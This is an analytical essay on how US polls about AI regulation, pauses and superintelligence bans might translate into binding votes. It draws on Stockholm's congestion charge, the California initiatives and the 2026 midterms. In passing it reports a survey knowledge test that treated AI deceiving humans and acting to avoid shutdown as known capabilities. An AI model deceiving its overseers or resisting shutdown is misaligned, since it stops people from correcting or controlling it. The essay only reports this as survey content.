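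| They have little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI | 67% | 16% |
| AI is advancing too quickly | 63% | 12% |
| AI will be bad for society | 40% | 0% |

These are minimums, and the real overlap is probably much larger. McClain (2026), in *How opinions and use of AI differ by age*, reports that young adults are the most likely to think AI will be bad for society. According to Landymore, in *Americans Have Turned Against AI in Incredible Numbers*, 48% of those under 30 think this and 66% use chatbots, so at least 14% must use chatbots even though they expect AI to be bad for society.

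It is not very odd for people to use chatbots while wanting AI to slow down. Thirty percent of adults say that chatbots help their productivity, and 5% say that they hurt it. Someone who gives up a useful chatbot loses that benefit and does almost nothing to slow AI down. Similarly, a commuter may want fewer cars on the road but would gain little by being the only one to stay at home.

Some people also have little choice about using AI. Among employed adults, 38% use chatbots for tasks at work, and Landymore notes that some bosses require it. In the same survey, 60% of adults said they read the AI summaries that search engines put at the top of results, which takes less effort than scrolling past them.

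Using a chatbot therefore shows that a person finds it worth the trouble, given that it exists and everyone else has it too. It doesn't show that they approve of how companies develop it or how governments regulate it. About six in ten adults aren't confident that US companies will develop and use AI responsibly. Similarly, not using a chatbot doesn't show that a person wants restrictions. Many of the 51% of adults who don't use chatbots may just have no use for them.

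### Stockholm's congestion charge

In 2006 Stockholm tried out a charge on cars crossing into or out of its centre on weekdays, and commuters got to vote on it. Each crossing cost about €1 to €2, depending on the time of day, with a maximum of €6 a day, according to *The Stockholm congestion charges*, a review of the first five years.

The small Green party forced Stockholm's congestion charge trial through, without public demand for it, in exchange for supporting a Social Democratic national government. Stockholm's Social Democratic mayor had promised not to introduce a charge. *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome* reports that the heated debate that followed made attitudes even more negative. Just before the trial, only 34% of people said they would probably or most likely vote for a permanent charge, according to TransportXtra's *Introducing road user charging need not be political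 suicide*. Another poll from around that time put support at 43%.

The trial ran from 3 January to 31 July. Traffic across the boundary fell by 22%, and opinion shifted quickly. In the last poll taken during the trial, 54% supported it, ACCESS Magazine (2016) reports. When the trial ended, traffic returned almost to its earlier level. In the September referendum, 53% of the city's voters backed the charge (ACCESS Magazine gives 52%).

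Stockholm brought its congestion charge back permanently in August 2007. *The Stockholm congestion charges* (Eliasson, 2014) reports that support later grew to include more than two-thirds of the population and all the political parties.

The gap was minus 10 or minus 19 points when measured from the polls before the trial, and plus 1 or 2 when measured from the last poll during it. The early polls may have accurately recorded what people thought at the time. Many people changed their minds after they saw what the charge did.

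On the day of the vote there had been no charge for seven weeks, so a no would have kept things as they were. Voters chose to bring back something they had tried, which is easier to explain by what they had learned than by a simple preference for the existing law. This fits the Fernandez–Rodrik model, in which people oppose a reform until they find out whether they gain from it. Voters may also have just got used to paying, though they had only seven months to do so.

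In *Stockholm votes ‘yes’ to congestion charging*, the environmental group Transport & Environment contrasts Stockholm with Edinburgh, where voters had to decide on a charge before experiencing one and a clear majority rejected it. In London, which introduced its charge without a trial vote of this kind, opposition was strongest beforehand and largely faded once the charge was working.

The comparison is suggestive, but the cities and their plans differed in other ways. *Political and Public Acceptability of Congestion Pricing* studied Stockholm when it was the only place where people had voted on road pricing after trying it. The majority was narrow and covered only the city itself. About half of the neighbouring municipalities held their own votes, which opponents had pushed for.

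A survey taken before a policy exists can therefore be right about how people would vote tomorrow but wrong about what they will think a year after the policy starts. It can overstate or understate later support, depending on what people learn in the meantime. Stockholm's drivers knew in advance that they would have to pay, but they didn't believe traffic would fall until they saw it happen. With labels on genetically modified food, voters saw the benefit from the start and heard about the cost later.

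Many people seem to want a trial before a policy is adopted, as Dalia found with basic income. Trials help most with policies like Stockholm's, whose results everyone can see within months. If a policy is meant to prevent a rare disaster, though, a successful trial looks much like nothing happening, and people may learn little about its benefits from living with it.

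## What surveys ask about AI regulation, pauses and bans

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in September 2026, 91% of American adults said it was important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI, while 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety could be evaluated. The same sample answered both questions, so the difference must come from what the pollsters asked.

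| Type of question | Subject | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Concern | Future AI systems could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| Regulation in general | The US should "establish guardrails for AI systems" | 91% very or somewhat important |
| A named rule | AI companies must meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development" | 86% support, 9% oppose |
| Slowing down | Companies should slow development down | 47% chose this |
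| A pause | Companies should "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated" | 30% chose this |

The last two rows come from a single question that asked respondents to pick one of four options for what US companies should do. Together, 77% wanted companies to slow down or stop, not far below the 86% who backed safety standards. The remaining 23% picked one of the other two options or gave no answer. The 30% who chose stopping preferred it to the other three options, but some of the 47% who chose slowing down would probably also support stopping if asked a yes-or-no question about it.

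Mentioning a drawback in the question about standards should make the 86% more trustworthy, but slower development isn't much of a drawback to people who want AI to slow down anyway. Support might have been lower if the pollsters had said that standards would raise prices or put jobs at risk.

### Concern and regulation in general

The level of concern depends on whether people can choose a middle answer. In the Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of AI* (2026), registered voters chose one of four descriptions of AI. 36% chose "a big threat", 35% "concerning", 21% "intriguing" and 8% "exciting", so 71% chose a negative description. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports a question with a middle option, where 52% said AI does equal amounts of harm and good, 39% said it does more harm and 9% said more good. Negative views far outnumbered positive ones in both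 surveys.

Questions about regulation in general have a similar problem, because "guardrails" could mean almost anything, including rules that already exist. In June and July 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked 1,320 adults to judge what the government had done so far to regulate AI. Of those adults, 68% said too little, 22% said about the right amount and 8% said too much (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

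That is still a large majority for more regulation, but it is 23 points below Quinnipiac's figure for guardrails. The samples differ, but part of the gap is probably because Annenberg's respondents had to compare what they wanted with what the government had already done. In the spring, 43% of people who expected AI's impact to be very positive also said the government had done too little, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026).

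### Named rules

AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) has the fullest set of questions on particular rules. The institute, a think tank that favours regulating AI, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026 and asked about federal oversight in eight ways. Support was highest when the choice was between mandatory safety and security standards and no regulation (78% to 8%).

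The wording of this comparison favored standards. The standards option described guardrails that would stop people from using AI to make bioweapons and stop AI from evading human control, while the alternative left users responsible for anything illegal. Respondents preferred required government review to voluntary review, a more realistic alternative, by 65% to 22%. When the institute described a rule without an alternative, 71% supported mandatory safety testing before release and 59% supported national-security testing of the most capable models.

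Support for oversight therefore varied by 19 points but never fell below a majority. The institute's agree-or-disagree questions drew even higher support. For example, 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch. People's tendency to agree with survey statements may have added a few points to that figure, and nobody told respondents what an off switch would involve or cost.

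Wording can change results much more when pollsters describe a bill in its opponents' terms. In 2024 California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to test those models for catastrophic risks and could have made the developers liable for resulting harm. The same institute polled Californians three times that summer, using descriptions that featured safety tests and liability, and found support of 59% to 70%.

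The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, told its poll respondents about a new state regulator, fines of tens of millions of dollars for small start-ups, and companies leaving California. Among those respondents, 28% supported the bill and 46% opposed it. The claim about start-ups was misleading because the bill was aimed at models that cost more than $100 million to train.

The Chamber's question read much like campaign material, so it shows how people react when they hear only the case against the bill. The institute's shorter descriptions show how they react to its main aims. Voters in a referendum would have heard both the aims and the case against them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, so there was no public vote to compare with either set of polls.

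### Slowing down

Americans give very consistent answers about the pace of AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on a poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. The table compares this poll with the surveys described in *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* and with a survey of 6,594 people by the Democratic polling firm Blue Rose Research (2026).

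| Survey | Date | Too fast | Right pace | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIMS | 2023 | about half | 30% | 2.5% |
| Blue Rose Research | March 2026 | 57% | 26% | 2% |
| AP-NORC (Labow) | September 2026 | 64% | 27% | 8% |

These surveys used different samples and wording, so the rise in the "too fast" column may not be a real trend. But very few people in any of them wanted AI to develop faster. A Pew survey in February 2026 fits this pattern, with 63% of respondents saying AI was developing "too quickly".

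An older test of wording had a similar result. In 2023, the AI Policy Institute asked people whether they preferred to slow AI development down or speed it up, and 72% chose slowing down while 8% chose speeding up. A more detailed version of the question raised the share who chose speeding up to 15%, but the share who chose slowing down stayed at 72%.

People can want AI to slow down without opposing it. In Blue Rose's survey, 44% were optimistic about AI's future and 41% were pessimistic. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which reports a September poll, concludes that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. Quinnipiac's respondents also preferred slowing down to stopping.

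### Pauses and bans

Surveys disagree far more about pauses and bans, and campaigners or political firms ran or paid for many of these surveys. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a poll that the institute commissioned. The institute released the poll alongside a public statement it had organised calling for a ban on superintelligence, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. Bryson Gillette, the public affairs firm that ran the poll, gives more detail in *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025).

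The firm published another poll a year later, which Mousicos (2026) covered in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, as the progressive news site Common Dreams reported.

| Proposal | Sample | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control (agree or disagree) | AI Policy Institute, 1,007 likely voters, June 2026 | 82% |
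| Pause advanced AI temporarily and ban superintelligence permanently | Data for Progress (Common Dreams), over 1,300 likely voters, September 2026 | 68% |
| An "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe | Future of Life Institute, 2,000 adults, September–October 2025 | 64% |
| A temporary ban on more powerful AI, if the alternative is no regulation | AI Policy Institute, as above | 63% |
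| Companies should not build superintelligent AI | Mousicos, 1,000 registered voters, September 2026 | 58% |
| Stop until safety can be evaluated, as one of four options | Quinnipiac University Poll, US adults, September 2026 | 30% |
| Never develop superhuman AI | Transformer, on the Future of Life Institute's poll | 30% |
| A temporary ban on more powerful AI, if the alternative is mandatory standards | AI Policy Institute, as above | 21% |

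Depending on the question, between a fifth and four-fifths of Americans in this table support stopping AI companies from building more powerful systems. The results differ mostly because respondents were offered different alternatives. In one AI Policy Institute survey, 63% chose a temporary ban, lasting until research proved the systems safe, when the alternative was no regulation, but 21% chose it when the alternative was mandatory standards. The institute interprets the 63% more as a rejection of unregulated AI than as a call for prohibition.

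Supporters of a pause can reasonably reply that the standards in that question had to keep AI from evading human control. If no company could meet them for its next model, the standards would stop development much as a ban would. Some respondents may have chosen standards because they expected the same protection without giving up AI that turned out to be safe.

People can also support several policies without saying which they prefer. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause, so at least 37% must have supported both. Supporting both isn't contradictory, even though a pause stops development and regulation lets it continue, because a law could impose them at different times. But we can't assume that everyone in the 64% would choose a pause over regulation.

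Transformer reports that 30% of respondents in the same poll said superhuman AI should never be developed, and another 34% would allow it only once it had been shown to be safe and controllable. The 58% who opposed building superintelligent AI in the later poll probably include both permanent and conditional opponents. That poll defined superintelligent AI as "smarter than humans at nearly everything", including scientific research, strategy and persuasion.

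In response to the Sanders–Casar question, 72% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans expressed support, but the question combined a temporary measure with a permanent one, so the results don't show which part people liked. According to Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the pause would last until a federal regulator had set safety rules. The bill would also direct the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence.

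Before asking about pauses, Bryson Gillette's interviewers described superhuman AI and told respondents that many researchers thought it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. They also asked respondents to rate reasons for and against developing it, and 67% considered solving major scientific problems a good reason to develop it, while 66% considered possible human extinction a good reason not to. Moore's argument about airport scanners implies that the poll measures what Americans think after a short briefing rather than what they thought beforehand.

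### Safety, innovation and China

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) tested how people trade safety against other goals in AI policy. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, they surveyed 14,239 people in December 2025 in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents saw pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or warfare, and chose the one they preferred from each pair. The proposals differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether regulation was national or international.

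This design, a conjoint experiment, shows how much each feature affects people's choices when they have to weigh it against others. Respondents were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first than one that put innovation first. Who was in charge and at what level mattered about a quarter as much.

A 12-point effect is smaller than the majorities in ordinary polls might suggest. If each proposal's goal was equally likely to be safety or innovation, half of the pairs had one proposal of each kind, and the safety proposal won about 62% of those. (Proposals paired with another that had the same goal won 50% of the time on average, so safety proposals won 56% overall and innovation proposals won 44%.) Still, the preference for safety held in all three areas of use and was among the strongest in the United States, though it wasn't statistically significant in China.

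Support for regulation in the experiment was also general, as even the less popular features got average ratings above the midpoint of the seven-point scale. But none of the proposals mentioned a price or said that another country would move ahead, so the results can't show how much safety people would give up to avoid either.

Rivalry with China is the obvious argument against a pause, and President Trump has used it. A Fox News poll of registered voters included this argument in its question (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). About 8 in 10 preferred developing AI carefully to manage the risks, and 2 in 10 preferred advancing rapidly "to stay ahead of countries like China".

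*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. Trump opposes slowing AI down, but 54% of Republicans thought it was developing too fast.

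These answers suggest that merely mentioning China doesn't overturn the preference for caution, but people do care about competing with other countries. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 59% called this competition a good reason to develop superhuman AI. Gallup found in 2025 that Americans wanted the country to advance in AI, but with safety rules and cooperation with other countries.

Most people would like both caution and the lead, and Fox doesn't tell respondents that caution would mean losing the lead. In a tougher test, pollsters would ask everyone about a pause, tell a random half of them that China was likely to overtake the United States during it, and compare the two groups' answers. They could tell a further group that China had agreed to the same pause. Comparing that group's answers with the others' would show how much support depends on other countries joining in.

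### How firmly people hold these views

Most people now say they are familiar with AI. In Annenberg's summer survey, 76% had heard at least a moderate amount about it, and in Gallup's 2026 survey, 70% called themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable. People who know about AI may still have no opinion on how to regulate it, but far more people have something to base one on than in the experiments with obscure bills.

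Bryson Gillette tried to measure people's knowledge of AI by asking what it could already do. High scorers were more worried, and 79% of them called possible human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of low scorers. This seems to count against the idea that concern about AI comes from ignorance.

However, the test gave people credit for knowing that AI can deceive humans and act to avoid being shut down, so it partly measured awareness of the risks. People who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert were more open to unrestricted development, with 46% supporting it. Lundgren and Tallberg also found more support for regulation among people who knew more about AI, which makes the link more believable.

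The low scorers most favoured heavy regulation and an immediate pause, yet 39% of them also supported unrestricted development. Some probably agreed with whatever they read. But the low scorers made up only 15% of the sample, and daily AI users were just as likely to support unrestricted development.

*The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September 2026 poll of 1,502 registered voters, commissioned for a group launched by the politician Alex Bores. Half said AI was moving too fast, but AI came last of 13 issues that respondents cared about.

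Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters surveyed in late May and early June thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction likely and still ranked at least two other issues higher. Perhaps they thought extinction was far off, or that politicians couldn't prevent it. Some may also have said "likely" without much thought.

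Rankings can make AI look less important to people than it is, because they compare it with issues like prices and health care. Most voters in the NBC exit poll called AI and data centers important, but they didn't have to choose them over other issues. People who rank AI low might still vote to limit it, since they can decide on a ballot measure without thinking AI is the country's biggest problem. But a low ranking does suggest that many haven't yet spent much time on the arguments.

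Opinions about AI have been fairly stable over a few months. In Annenberg's full samples, the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI went from 65% in spring 2026 to 68% that summer, a change that could easily be due to chance. More usefully, Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people both times and compared their answers. The correlation was 0.64 for AI's expected impact on the country, almost as high as for how often people used AI (0.66).

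By comparison, 13 in 20 people took the same side twice on Converse's typical question, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3 if equal numbers took each side. The AI answers look more stable partly because Converse's interviews were about two years apart, not four months, and because Annenberg's figure leaves out people who weren't sure. But a correlation of 0.64 is hard to explain if most people were answering at random. Annenberg doesn't give a correlation for the question about regulation.

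Views have moved more over longer periods. The share of Gallup's respondents who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Among adults under 30, it rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026. The share of Quinnipiac's respondents who expected AI to do more harm than good in people's daily lives was 44% in April 2025, 55% in March 2026 and 53% that September.

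Demand for regulation has changed less. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of people who said the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in 2026, according to TechRadar's *Most Americans think the pace of AI development is moving too fast*. In the AP-NORC poll, more people trusted neither party on AI (39%) than trusted Democrats more (23%) or Republicans more (21%).

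## How much support for AI limits would survive a binding decision

The United States has no national referendum, so Americans are unlikely ever to vote directly on pausing AI. The binding decision will usually be a vote in Congress or a state legislature, which the president or a governor can veto. Voters influence it mainly by electing those officials. Citizens of 21 states can also put a proposed law on the ballot, and at the end of 2025 it looked as though Californians might soon vote on AI.

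At the national level, majority support for AI limits isn't enough while President Trump opposes slowing AI down, because Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in both houses. Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026 (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*), but an override would still need many Republican votes.

States can act on their own, though Trump has tried to limit this too. In December 2025 he signed an order to start legal challenges to state AI laws he considers too burdensome. According to *AI's New Test on California's Direct Democracy* (Klaus, Singer and Baldassare, 2025), the order suggests leaving child safety to the states.

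### The California initiatives

Ballotpedia's *Five ballot initiatives filed in California to regulate artificial intelligence* (2025) describes five proposals that campaigners hoped to put to voters in November 2026.

| Sponsor | Main idea | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Jim Steyer, head of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media | Keep minors off certain chatbots and let people claim damages for harm | Steyer dropped it for a joint measure with OpenAI |
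| OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT | Tell minors when a companion chatbot is AI, and block content that encourages suicide | OpenAI dropped it for the joint measure |
| Poornima Ramarao and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity | Create a board that could reverse a research charity's conversion into a business | No sign that it reached the ballot |
| Alexander Oldham | Create a commission to license and oversee AI companies | Oldham withdrew it |
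| Alexander Oldham | Make AI companies file plans for serving the public interest | Oldham withdrew it |

Oldham's licensing proposal would have been the closest thing to a binding vote on slowing AI. Companies would have had to notify a seven-member commission before expanding what their systems could do, and the commission could have limited the expansion if a company's safety plan was inadequate. The state cleared the proposal for signature gathering on 5 February 2026, and Oldham withdrew it three weeks later, according to Ballotpedia's *California Establish AI Safety Commission Initiative (2026)*. Oldham withdrew the other proposal the same day, according to *County Clerk/Registrar of Voters (CC/ROV) Memorandum #26045* (Hackeling, 2026).

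These failures don't show that public support is weak, because collecting signatures is expensive and most California initiatives fail at that stage. Each proposal needed 546,651 valid signatures, which would cost about $8.2 million to collect at the 2024 average of $15.08 per required signature. Ramarao's campaign published an open letter asking Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and other very rich people for money. Klaus and colleagues report that 401 of the 2,152 initiatives submitted since 1911 reached the ballot and 35% of those passed, so about one in 15 of all submitted initiatives succeeded.

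The children's measure had financial backing. In January 2026 OpenAI and Common Sense Media agreed on a joint version that would have required companies to identify young users, protect them from emotional manipulation and undergo annual safety audits. KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot* reports that Steyer said Common Sense Media's polling showed overwhelming support among voters of all parties for stronger protections. Two legislators who had written chatbot bills told KQED that the legislature still had a role, and one, Steve Padilla, said it should be the one to deal with the issue.

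In March the privacy group EPIC (2026) joined a coalition that urged OpenAI to withdraw the measure fully. The coalition argued that the measure would limit families' ability to sue and let a company write its own rules. One critic quoted by LAist said a ballot measure can serve "as a negotiating arm within the legislature". California law makes this easy, because sponsors can withdraw an initiative before the election if legislators offer them a deal.

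There is no sign that the joint measure reached the ballot either, but the legislature passed a law on the same subject, Adam's Law, which Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. The law, named after a teenager who died by suicide after using ChatGPT, requires age verification, parental controls and crisis support. It also makes companies liable if they don't take reasonable steps to prevent several kinds of harmful output. Forlini (2026) reports in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* that OpenAI lobbied to shape the bill and then supported it, while Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, negotiated an exemption because it doesn't allow users under 18.

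### What legislators do with public support

Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill in October 2025 that would have kept chatbots from anyone under 18 unless companies could ensure they wouldn't encourage self-harm or have sexual conversations. Lima-Strong's *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* (2025) reports that technology groups had lobbied aggressively and that Newsom signed a narrower bill instead. The vetoed bill's sponsor blamed a "relentless multimillion-dollar pressure campaign" in Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025).

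The sponsor had an obvious reason to blame lobbyists. But if lobbying did stop the bill, the veto isn't evidence of whether voters wanted it, because a governor can reject a popular bill. The legislature's approval isn't good evidence either, since legislatures can pass bills that few people have heard of.

Supporters can also win a vote in the legislature and get less than they wanted. In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws on independent checks of AI systems, both of which Anthropic supported, according to the Associated Press' *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids* (2026). One, Senate Bill 813, creates organisations that can assess AI models for safety. Senator McNerney's office, which wrote the bill, describes the new framework as voluntary, whereas the 86% of Americans who supported independent safety standards in Quinnipiac's poll were asked about standards that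 companies would have to meet. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, technology trade associations opposed even the voluntary version.

Voters in a referendum accept or reject a whole proposal, but legislators can keep its popular name and change what it requires. A gap in percentage points can't capture that change, so anyone comparing polls with laws also has to compare what the poll proposed with what the law requires.

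### Did AI move votes in the midterms?

AI was a much bigger subject in the November 2026 elections than in any earlier election. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races for Congress or governor with advertisements about holding technology companies accountable, and reported that about $60 million was spent on them. From 2020 to 2024, Democrats and their allies ran only two advertisements that mentioned Big Tech.

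Tech Oversight, an advocacy group that opposes the big technology companies, points out that political campaigns test their messages before paying to broadcast them. The ads are therefore fair evidence that Democratic strategists thought criticizing technology companies would win votes. They are weaker evidence about AI, because their most common theme was that technology companies and data centers raised the cost of living or bought influence in Washington. Some candidates also warned about the dangers of AI or called for a pause on data centers.

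The industry's own money went through super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The two largest AI super PAC networks are Leading the Future, which has opposed state AI laws, and Public First, which favours regulation. They spent $50.7 million in the primaries, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The Intercept.

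They spent $21.3 million of that supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill in New York's legislature. Bores lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher. His loss is some evidence against the idea that voters reward politicians who want to limit AI, but it comes from a single district, where voters were choosing between people rather than policies. Bores told The Intercept that the spending had drawn more attention to AI as an issue.

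AI super PACs mostly stayed out of close races in the general election. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races, and Leading the Future had $34 million in the bank. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes this as a change of tactics in the face of a backlash from both parties. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans the super PACs backed also lost. Public First called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's efforts against regulation.

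Public First is not neutral, and Republicans did badly overall, so many of these candidates might have lost regardless of the AI industry's involvement. Win rates are also easy to manipulate. The cryptocurrency network Fairshake advertised 86 wins in 93 races, but *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

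Chow's report that anger over data centers helped Democrats win is plausible, but the NBC exit poll can't confirm it, because a voter can call AI a major factor and still vote for their usual party. Researchers would learn more by comparing districts where Democrats campaigned on data centers with similar districts where they didn't.

Even a popular position may win few votes if people care more about other things. In the survey Jain reported, 6% of voters put AI among their two most important issues. Suppose, as an illustration, that the same share of voters decide on AI alone and split 80 to 20 for the candidate who favours limits. Their votes would add 3.6 points to that candidate's margin, which is enough to decide a close race but not most others.

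### Two illustrations

The figures below are illustrations, not forecasts. They show how much support AI limits would have in a referendum if support fell as much as it did for some earlier proposals.

Quinnipiac found 86% in favour of independent safety standards and 9% against. Among those who took a side, support was 90.5% (86 out of 95). In Nevada's vote on background checks, support was 35.6 points below the estimate from national surveys. If support for safety standards fell short by the same amount, they would still pass with about 55%. The table shows the results for other shortfalls.

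| Where the shortfall comes from | Points lost | Safety standards would get |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap in Fisher and Renwick's final polls | 3.3 | 87% |
| The earlier example of regression to the mean | 11 | 80% |
| Average of the four votes on background checks | 30 | 60% |
| Nevada's vote on background checks | 35.6 | 55% |
| Washington state's vote on food labels, compared with a national poll | 44 | 46% |

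Safety standards would win in four of the five rows, and they would keep a majority even if they lost 40 points. But support has fallen that far before. In the national poll on food labels, 93% were in favour, a larger share than supports safety standards, and the measure in Washington still lost.

The 3.3 points in the top row are too small a discount for an issue poll. By the time pollsters take final polls, respondents have heard the arguments and are asked about the actual proposal, so most of the fall in support has usually happened already. Subtracting 3.3 points from the national figure of 93% would have predicted a yes vote of about 90%, but the actual yes vote was 48.9%. No AI limit has been through a campaign like that, so Quinnipiac's 86% is more like the 93% than like a final poll.

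A full stop to the development of powerful AI starts with much less support. Only 30% of Quinnipiac's respondents chose it, so it lacks a majority even before subtracting any support it might lose in a binding decision. Another 47% chose slowing development down, so 77% wanted one or the other, but a law would have to specify which.

In a yes-or-no vote on stopping, some of the people who preferred slowing down would probably vote yes. Supporters of a stop would need a little over two-fifths of that group (20 of its 47 points) to reach 50% if everybody else voted no. They might get that many at the start of a campaign, since 64% supported an immediate pause when the Future of Life Institute's pollsters asked directly. But losing 14 points would bring that support down to 50%.

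A law to slow AI development might start with support nearer 77%. It would then fail if it lost more than 27 points, which is slightly less than the background check measures lost on average. Its sponsors would also have to say how the slowdown would work, and each method would give opponents something different to attack.

### Which option would keep things as they are?

All these illustrations treat an AI limit as the change option, as it would be in law. Supporters of a pause can argue that it is the cautious choice, because people would keep the chatbots they already use, and their jobs and schools would have time to adapt. The nuclear freeze and the Swiss moratorium on genetically modified crops also required people to give up very little, and both did well with voters. Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, so many may see the companies as the ones forcing change on everybody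 else.

Opponents of limits can reply that people already count on AI progress. Patients are hoping for new treatments, businesses have made plans that depend on better models, and some workers and investors expect to earn money from the industry's growth. If people expect these gains, giving them up will feel like a loss even though nobody has them yet. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, emphasized the benefits when he told KQED that AI is "an empowerment tool" that helps people solve hard problems.

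How much support would survive probably depends on how long the pause lasts. In the first few months most people would notice little difference. After several years they might think about the medicines or wages they could have had, especially if other countries had carried on developing AI. A pause "until AI is proven safe" has no end date, so opponents could call it permanent and supporters could call it a short delay, but both would be guessing.

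How much support survives also depends on the kind of limit. A pause on training more powerful models leaves current products alone, but the chatbot bill that Newsom vetoed could have taken away products teenagers were already using. In Switzerland, a halt to new reactors won 7 or 8 points more of the vote than closing existing ones. If AI is similar, a limit on future models would have a small advantage over a limit on present ones. This would matter in a close vote, but it wouldn't make up for a 30-point drop in support.

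### Do the polls amount to a mandate?

People who treat AI polls as a mandate can point to their consistency. Pollsters of all kinds find that far more Americans want AI to slow down than to speed up, and that majorities of both parties want safety rules. Support for independent standards would survive a fall as large as Nevada's. Views on AI's impact were also fairly stable when Annenberg interviewed the same people twice.

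They can also point to how companies and politicians behave. In 2025 OpenAI argued against state-by-state regulation, and its president gave tens of millions of dollars to Leading the Future. A year later the company was praising Adam's Law. Companies don't usually change course in response to opinions they expect to disappear. But OpenAI may have had other reasons, including lawsuits and the wish to help write rules that other states might copy.

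On this view, the lack of strict national laws reflects the industry's influence rather than public uncertainty. This is a reasonable reply to anyone who treats a veto as evidence of weak support. It doesn't help much with predicting a referendum, because the same companies could spend their money on persuading voters instead.

People who call the support shallow first point out that most voters have had little need to think about AI limits. AI ranked last of 13 issues in Gold's report. Few polls mention the drawbacks of a limit, and campaigners who want limits paid for several of the polls that found the highest support for a pause. For two decades, background checks polled about as well as AI safety standards do now, but Maine voters still rejected them.

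Support for AI limits already varies a lot with wording. Californians backed Senate Bill 1047 by wide margins when its supporters described it and opposed it when the Chamber of Commerce did. When Klaus and colleagues asked Californians in summer 2025 about family members using AI for companionship, 46% were concerned and 43% were not. The researchers saw "no clear mandate in either direction" and noted that voters who are in doubt tend to vote no. Steyer's polling on nearly the same subject had found overwhelming support for protecting children. The two results are compatible, because someone can be relaxed about their own family and still want rules for everyone's children.

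The data center votes show that Americans will vote for strict limits on a part of the AI industry when the result is binding, sometimes by margins as large as those in surveys. But they don't show that voters would limit AI itself, because people were mostly objecting to a building near their homes and could block it without losing access to any AI service.

The sceptics have a much better case against a full stop than against safety standards. A full stop lacks support as a first choice even before a campaign, while safety standards have enough support to survive most of the shortfalls in the table. But polls can't establish a mandate for "safety standards" in general, because the term could cover both a law that requires an annual report and a law that blocks a company's next model.

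### Surveys that would help decide

Pollsters could test most of this without waiting for a referendum, starting with ballot wording. California officials have already written a neutral title and summary for Oldham's AI Safety Commission. A pollster could read these to half the sample and ask the other half about "independent safety standards". If support were 25 points lower with the official summary, much of the present majority would depend on the vagueness of the question.

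Next, pollsters could tell people about a drawback of a pause and vary it between groups. One group might hear that a pause would raise the price of AI services by $5 a month, another that it would raise the price by $20, and a third that it would delay some new medicines by two years. The two sides would dispute any single estimate, but pollsters could still learn how large a drawback has to be before support falls below half. Another group should hear about the possible harms of going ahead, such as jobs lost to AI.

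Pollsters could also give people arguments from both sides, ideally written by the campaigners themselves. They would split respondents into four groups, which would hear only the case for a limit, only the case against, both or neither. About 400 people in each group would be enough to detect a 10-point difference four times out of five, so testing one proposal would take about 1,600 people. If support stays near its starting level among people who hear both sides, it is probably robust. If it falls towards 50%, the sceptics are right about how untested it was.

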